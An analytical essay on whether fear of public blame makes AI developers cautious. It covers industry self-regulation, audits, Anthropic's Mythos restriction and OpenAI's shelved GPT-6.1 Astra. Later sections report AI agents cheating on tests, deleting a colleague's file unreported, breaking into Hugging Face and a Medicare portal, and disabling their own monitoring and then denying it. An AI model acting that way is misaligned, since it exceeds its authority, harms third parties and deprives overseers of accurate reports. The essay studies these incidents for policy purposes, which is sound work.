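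The signatories also said they addressed the government because each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented when signing that nobody is willing to stop alone, so the companies have to coordinate to survive. If they are right, pressure from a company's own employees, even sincere ones, will not be enough, because the company would expect a less cautious rival to overtake it.

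Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the statement was too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies' systems or machines that replace humanity, so readers and signatories could each choose the meaning they preferred. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Both are probably right, because a statement mild enough for an employer to endorse attracts more signatures but puts less pressure on the employer.

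Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved list withheld their names. Some may have feared trouble at work even though their employers supported the statement, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

### The most a company can lose

Public backlash cannot make a company lose more than everything it has. This limit matters little for ordinary scandals, but a catastrophe could do far more harm than any developer is worth.

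In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer would gain $50 million by releasing it, a twentieth of the expected harm, which makes the release a very bad deal for the public.

Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion and thinks that, after a disaster, there is a 50% chance that people would blame it and the company would collapse. Its expected loss is

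1/10,000 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $5 million

This is a tenth of what it would gain, so it releases the model. A company worth $1 trillion that was certain to take the blame would expect to lose

1/10,000 × 1 × $1 trillion = $100 million

This is twice the gain, so the company holds the model back. But even this company counts only a tenth of the expected harm. Other combinations give different results.

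| Company's value | Chance of blame | Expected loss | Decision when the gain is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | $5 million | Release |
| $100 billion | 100% | $10 million | Release |
| $1 trillion | 20% | $20 million | Release |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $50 million | Either |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $100 million | Hold back |

Whether reputational risk deters a release depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the company is blamed, the company's value and the gain from releasing. The size of the disaster doesn't matter once the harm exceeds the company's value, because making it ten times larger adds nothing to the company's expected loss.

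The chance of disaster is the hardest of the four to know, and the decision depends heavily on it. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the $100 billion company would expect to lose $50 million and would have no reason to prefer releasing the model. Two honest managers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a risk, and years without an accident would not show which of them was right.

The example also overstates how cautious large companies would be, because it gives them the same gain as small ones, and a bigger company usually has more customers to sell to. With a 1 in 10,000 risk and certain blame, any gain above 0.01% of a company's value is enough to justify a release. For the trillion-dollar company, that threshold is $100 million, so it would go ahead if it expected to gain $500 million.

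The company would then also spend too little on safety. Suppose $200 million of testing could halve the risk. The testing would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million but the company's own expected loss by only $50 million, so a company that cared only about its value would skip it.

One reply to this argument is that managers care about more than the value of their company. They would not want their names attached to a massacre, and a large enough catastrophe might kill them or their families. Another is that many shareholders also own pieces of the whole economy through pension and index funds, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them much more than losing their stake in one developer. These motives are real, but managers would have to take a 1 in 10,000 chance seriously, and shareholders would have to know about the risk and press the company to act.

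Lawsuits have the same limit. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might do, and a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $100 billion. The example therefore supports safety rules that apply before a release more than it supports replacing public blame with liability afterwards.

### When companies share one reputation

A disaster at one company may make people distrust its whole industry. The industry then has more at stake than any one member does, so blame can lead to larger losses than a single company could suffer.

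The prospect of shared losses does not by itself make each company more careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster at any one of ten AI companies would cost each of them $200 billion, or $2 trillion in all. A company that decides alone how much testing to do will count only its own $200 billion. The other nine would lose $1.8 trillion between them, so they have a strong reason to inspect it and punish it for cutting corners, if they have any means of doing so.

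In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in nuclear power everywhere. American nuclear operators concluded that another accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all, and before the end of the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help prevent one. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

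INPO sent experienced staff to inspect and grade every plant. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of his peers. Rees credited this system with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed.

Companies also faced sanctions beyond embarrassment. They needed INPO's approval for some of their insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO complained for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised management to the company's directors, and the top executives left. Pressure from other companies worked much better once a regulator had acted.

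Chemical companies tried something similar with weaker sanctions. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, and required members to follow codes of practice on safety and the environment. It did so in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

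Industries other than chemicals shared this motive. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, observed that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Companies evidently treat a bad collective reputation as a problem they have to solve together.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies and found that the members were cleaning up more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will exploit it. Lenox later explained that the whole industry bears much of the damage when a member falls short, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. A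 company with a poor record may gain the most from joining, because the programme makes it look respectable.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the same newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Public pressure therefore seems to have helped make chemical companies cleaner in general, even though the programme meant to relieve that pressure did not.

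King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. If so, two academics with no power over the industry made its self-regulation stricter by publishing an unflattering comparison.

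AI developers currently look more like the chemical companies of the 1990s than the nuclear operators. They have no common inspector that can embarrass a chief executive, and no insurer that requires inspections. They also compete directly, whereas most electricity companies at the time of Three Mile Island had their own territories and could share safety lessons without losing customers. Some AI developers are in China, and individuals who release models from home will not join a trade association.

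The state lawmakers who wrote to AI companies in September 2026 nonetheless wanted them to cooperate, because they thought coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The experts who spoke to Nolan added that someone neutral would need to verify that every company was keeping to the same rules. The chemical industry had at first lacked such a verifier.

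The nuclear and chemical industries both acted only after an accident. The nuclear industry was lucky that the accident that prompted it to act killed nobody at the time, while the chemical industry wrote its codes only after thousands of people had died. A shared reputation might therefore make AI companies police one another only after a first disaster, whose severity nobody can control.

### Blame after an irreversible release

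Public backlash after a catastrophe would come too late to recall any open weights involved. The threat of backlash can still deter developers beforehand, just as the threat of prison deters murderers, but the delay probably makes it less frightening. People may find a dangerous use for a model years after its release, when the managers responsible have moved on and early investors have sold their shares. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a loss of $100 billion ten years from now as equivalent to about $39 billion today. A start-up that expects to sell itself within two years may ignore the loss.

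More seriously, irreversibility removes the chance to learn from a mistake in time to correct it. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, heard the complaints and restored the old one within days. A developer that publishes the weights of a model capable of helping to start a pandemic may regret it just as much, but it can't recall the weights and could apply the lesson only to its next model.

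Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers might not assess the risks properly unless required to. They therefore recommended that governments enforce standards through measures such as licences, fines and liability. They also suggested that companies release models in stages and let outside researchers study them without access to the weights. Some companies have held back models without a public failure prompting them, so the doubt about voluntary assessment does not apply to every developer.

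### Publishing test results before anyone suffers

If people could see a danger before it caused harm, they could blame a developer for the danger itself. The best evidence that this can work comes from software that misjudged people's faces, which is a much smaller problem.

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament with a wide range of skin tones. The products were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers warned the companies in December 2017, then named them publicly in February 2018.

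Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the products that August, along with two that the first audit had not covered. All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

| Company | Gap between the best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 percentage points | 16.7 |
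| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. Error rates were higher for the two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

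This last comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers only five companies and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The speed and size of the changes at the other three are stronger evidence. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since none of them would have wanted to be the last to fix the problem.

Allmendinger and colleagues mention a case of physical harm, in which injuries at American mines fell after the operators had to disclose safety records in financial filings. But miners work for the company that might hurt them, so this is also an example of harm to counterparties.

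The face-analysis companies had an easy choice in one respect, because fixing the fault made their software more accurate overall, which their customers wanted anyway. A developer that makes its model refuse more questions about viruses may annoy biologists who pay for it and gain no customers.

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that might put similar pressure on AI developers. It has results from 17 sets of tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios, repeats each variant five times and looks for shortcuts such as tampering with the score. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a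 large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best models. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference that a ranking by company would have hidden. Open models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also points out that most public data on AI model safety come from the developers, which makes an outside ranking more useful.

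It is too early to know whether the tracker changes what companies do. Finding out would require a second round of tests like the one Buolamwini and Raji ran, ideally including some models that Gray Swan had tested without publishing the results.

### Whether tests can cover catastrophic risks

An agent that deletes a colleague's file is a nuisance, but such behaviour may be a sign of worse to come. In the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

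However, a low score is less informative than a high one. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Cheating can also make test results unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding it in all of the institute's capability tests. A model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

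Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model gets through 125 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 2.4% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might happen.

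Gray Swan tests directly for four kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For chemical and biological weapons, it measures how often prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards succeed. The biological weapons prompts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model may block the same trick every time, and a developer may ban the user long before the hundredth attempt. The 2.9% figure also measures only whether the model answered, not whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

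Gray Swan's test is much less useful for measuring the danger of open-weight models, because attackers can remove their safeguards. The danger then depends on what the model can do without them, which OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss. Gray Swan tests models after release, when the developer can still correct a hosted model but not an open one. Outsiders can expose an irreversible danger in time only if the developer gives them the model before releasing it.

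Even an early and accurate test is useful only if its results reach someone who will act on them. A business that wants an AI agent to manage its files has reason to avoid one that cheats, so Gray Swan's ranking on cheating could reduce developers' sales. The same business has little reason to choose a model because it is better at refusing to help terrorists, since an attack would probably harm someone else. Published results on biological weapons are more likely to influence employees, insurers and legislators than customers, and of these groups only legislators can make every developer in their country respond.

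## Models held back before any public failure

In 2026, two leading developers are known to have held back models that had not failed in public. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it was unusually good at hacking. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Fear of public blame may have contributed to both decisions, but deterrence is hard to observe, and other motives explain the decisions at least as well.

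### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only through a programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme began with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. The release was gated, and participants never received the model's weights.

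Anthropic said it held the model back because the model could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which would help attackers as well as defenders. In a passage Willison reproduced, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, found the risk credible and the delay reasonable.

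Others suspected that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not making available commercially.

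### How large the jump was

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was about three months ahead.

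Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show the difference.

These tests mostly measured how well a model exploits a flaw it already knows about. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.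 Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement, though a less dramatic one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving fast, with the largest gains on multi-stage simulated attacks.

Anthropic therefore did not invent the danger. That doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, since a company can advertise a true fact.

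### Nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. Project Glasswing's participants could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

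Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes new safeguards in which separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in general, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

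Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it shut off access for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a narrow way around the safeguards, but thought this method revealed nothing that other public models could not reveal. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

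The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered officials more early access. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The order shows that Anthropic could withdraw these models within hours, because it had never published the weights. The decisions to hold back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra therefore don't test whether reputational risk deters an irreversible release. OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss for more safety tests comes closer to testing this.

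### The explanations for Anthropic's caution

Government pressure kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, but it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's April decision to hold back Mythos Preview, because no comparable order is known to have preceded it. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government, though over military uses of its models rather than their release, and it may have expected officials to intervene if Mythos Preview caused damage. It could also have expected lawsuits if the model helped attackers, but it gave no sign that a particular liability determined its decision.

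Customers' needs explain more of the decision to restrict the model. The companies in Project Glasswing run much of the software that attackers would have targeted. Some of them also sell access to Anthropic's models, and many organisations that depend on their software buy from Anthropic. A wave of hacking would therefore have hurt Anthropic's customers and business partners as well as strangers. A developer could restrict such a model for commercial reasons and still be careless about a danger that mainly threatened people it did no business with.

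*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest why such a developer would choose a short restriction. In it, a laboratory decides how long defenders should have a new AI model before attackers get it. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a repair, and wait for users to install it. If both get the AI model on the same day, the attacker tends to finish first.

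In an invented example, each step takes two weeks on average, except sending out a finished repair, which takes one. The attacker is ready after four weeks, and the repair goes out after seven. If a better model halves the two-week steps, the attacker is still ready first, after two weeks, and the repair goes out after four. But if the defender gets the original model four weeks before the attacker, who cannot start without it, the repair goes out in week seven and the attacker is not ready until week eight.

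Landolt and colleagues assume that a laboratory's payoff rises when defenders do better and falls as delaying release loses it business. The laboratory should therefore extend the defenders' head start until another week would lose it more than the added protection is worth. They find that a head start beats both immediate release and keeping the model from everyone, though they took their estimates of how fast attackers and defenders work from a panel of language models.

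Anthropic's behaviour looks much like this, and the calculation doesn't require fear of blame. But the model simply assumes the laboratory cares how defenders fare. A real laboratory might care out of conscience, because the defenders are its customers, or because it would be blamed if they lost.

A developer also has to be able to afford the delay. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $626 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have raised that by 5%, a figure made up for illustration, nine weeks of restriction cost about $282 million in sales. The actual loss may have been much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. If Anthropic could not have served many more users in April, it lost few sales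 by restricting access. Anthropic did not give the shortage as a reason for the restriction, but the shortage makes the restriction weaker evidence that the company was willing to sacrifice revenue.

The publicity also helped Anthropic. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argued that talking about extreme risks had been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out, and mentioned an employee who had joined because of its reputation for safety. But such a reputation can also restrain a company. Klein and Leffler thought that an advertised brand gives a seller something to lose by cheating. Because Anthropic had said publicly in April that the model was dangerous, people would blame it more harshly if it then released a similar one without protection and a disaster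 followed.

The record best fits the explanation that Anthropic held the model back out of conviction and because of its policy. The company said in April that it would wait for better safeguards, spent the next two months building them, and then released a model with them. A company that mainly feared bad press could have done the same, so fear of blame is also a plausible motive, though there is no direct evidence for it.

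### What Anthropic told investors

Statements to investors are a useful check on statements to the public. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). In other words, the company told investors that L, the business it would lose through blame, could be substantial. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

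The State of AI considered these warnings more meaningful than the company's earlier ones because managers can be held liable for what a prospectus contains. That is partly right, but liability also gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of. The warning shows that Anthropic thought its reputation could suffer, but not that this possibility influenced anyone in April.

Anthropic's statements about losing business through caution are more informative, because a company selling shares has little reason to exaggerate such losses. To catch misuse, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep records of all use of Fable 5 for 30 days, even if they would prefer it kept none. It said in June that this policy had "real costs for us with customers". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), pointed out that the S-1 also discusses the problem, and listed it among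 the reasons the company's growth had slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. The other reasons included disappointing models and strong competition, so nobody can say how much business the policy lost.

Caution can also damage a company's reputation. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal concerned how a customer could use its models rather than whether to release one, but it is the clearest case here of the company accepting a major setback for a principle.

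According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that commercial goals and competitive pressure affect its safety decisions. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that the company would not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It had an obvious reason to do so, since it was now addressing investors seeking a return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors would value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance profit against a stated public purpose.

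Investors in Anthropic will have little power to make it bolder or more careful about releases. Under the structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who dislike a release decision can still sell their shares.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing included little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. SEC filings exist to inform investors, so this is a complaint about the law as much as about Anthropic. Anthropic was more forthcoming than other companies typically are. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings almost never covered harms to society at large, whereas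 Anthropic named surveillance by authoritarian governments, the concentration of power and risks to human existence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

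The stated reason was OpenAI's own policy. After the backlash over GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, the company had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and seventeen months later it did so. If that promise influenced the decision, the backlash over one model helped stop the release of another, though OpenAI has not made this connection itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said more generally that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

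OpenAI would have made the same decision to hold the model back even if it had cared only about its customers. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a defective product.

Fear of blame is more plausible here than in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI had already failed in public, though not with GPT-6.1 Astra. In July it had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face. In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system, and three American state legislators wrote to AI companies about misbehaving models. If Astra had caused another incident, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a model it knew tended to overstep, and the test results would have been damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Officials might also have pressed OpenAI in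 private, though no order to shelve the model is known.

The publicity value is harder to assess. The news came out through a newspaper rather than a launch announcement, which suggests that OpenAI was not mainly seeking praise. But a named executive explained the decision in a way that made the company look responsible.

The developer probably gave up little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the replacement, customers waited at most about two months longer for a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to behave better, since it cheated the least of all the models in Gray Swan's tests. Outsiders can't tell how much better, because Gray Swan published no result for GPT-6.1 Astra.

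### What would separate the motives

A deceptive model that exceeds its authority is bad for customers and the public, and for the developer's reputation and legal position, so the decision to shelve it does not show which of these concerns mattered most. Cases where the motives conflict would be more informative.

| Possible main motive | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Fear of public blame | More caution about harms that people would trace to the company than about equally serious harms they would not |
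| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice that changed the plan, or an earlier release in countries with weaker liability |
| Government pressure | Requests or threats from officials before the decision |
| Customers' needs | Strict rules about faults that annoy buyers, and lax ones about misuse that hurts only strangers |
| The company's safety policy | A result that crossed a limit written down in advance, and a release once a model met it |
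| Conviction | Expensive delays that the company did not announce |
| Publicity | Prominent announcements, and little restraint where nobody is watching |
| Lack of computing power | Wider access as soon as capacity grew, whether or not the safeguards had improved |

Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards while it was still short of computing power, which is some evidence that the shortage was not the main reason for the earlier restriction. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports conviction as a motive, although some customers and employees probably admired the refusal.

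The most useful evidence is private: minutes of the meetings where managers decided, the test results they had seen, and their estimates of what a delay would cost. A court could order a company to produce such records, and a former employee might describe them. Even then, there may be no single reason to find, because several people usually make such decisions and may agree for different reasons. A safety researcher could have believed the model was dangerous while a colleague in marketing worried about bad press.

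A competitor's release would be another good test of a company's motives. If a rival published an equally dangerous model, the public would have less reason to single out the more careful company, and that company would lose more business by waiting. If it still waited, it would probably be acting on conviction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI faced this test here. Anthropic's restriction ended after nine weeks, and by Epoch AI's measure no public model had matched Mythos Preview by then.

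### What outsiders knew about OpenAI's agents

People also can't blame a developer for failures they don't know about, and OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that the public learns of many failures late, and often only because the developer chooses to report them.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anyone who chose an AI agent that summer would not have known about most of them. On 20 October the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had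 no satisfying explanation.

The most serious delay followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). For about three months, the breach could not damage trust in OpenAI because the people who might have objected did not know about it.

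OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the list, since most of the cases might otherwise have stayed secret. It may also have thought disclosure would do less damage than an exposé, or wanted to satisfy regulators, who increasingly expect incident reports. A developer that reports 19 failures looks worse than one that reports none, even if the other has had more. If the public punishes companies according to how many failures they admit, companies have a reason to admit fewer, which makes reputation a weaker check.

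The known consequences for OpenAI were mainly political. Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter control of AI. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

There was little sign that customers had left. Mowshowitz judged that in the third quarter, which included the Hugging Face affair, Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's Astra models had impressed people. His judgment is weak evidence about the effect of the Medicare breach, because the Australian government found out about the breach only in the last month of that quarter.
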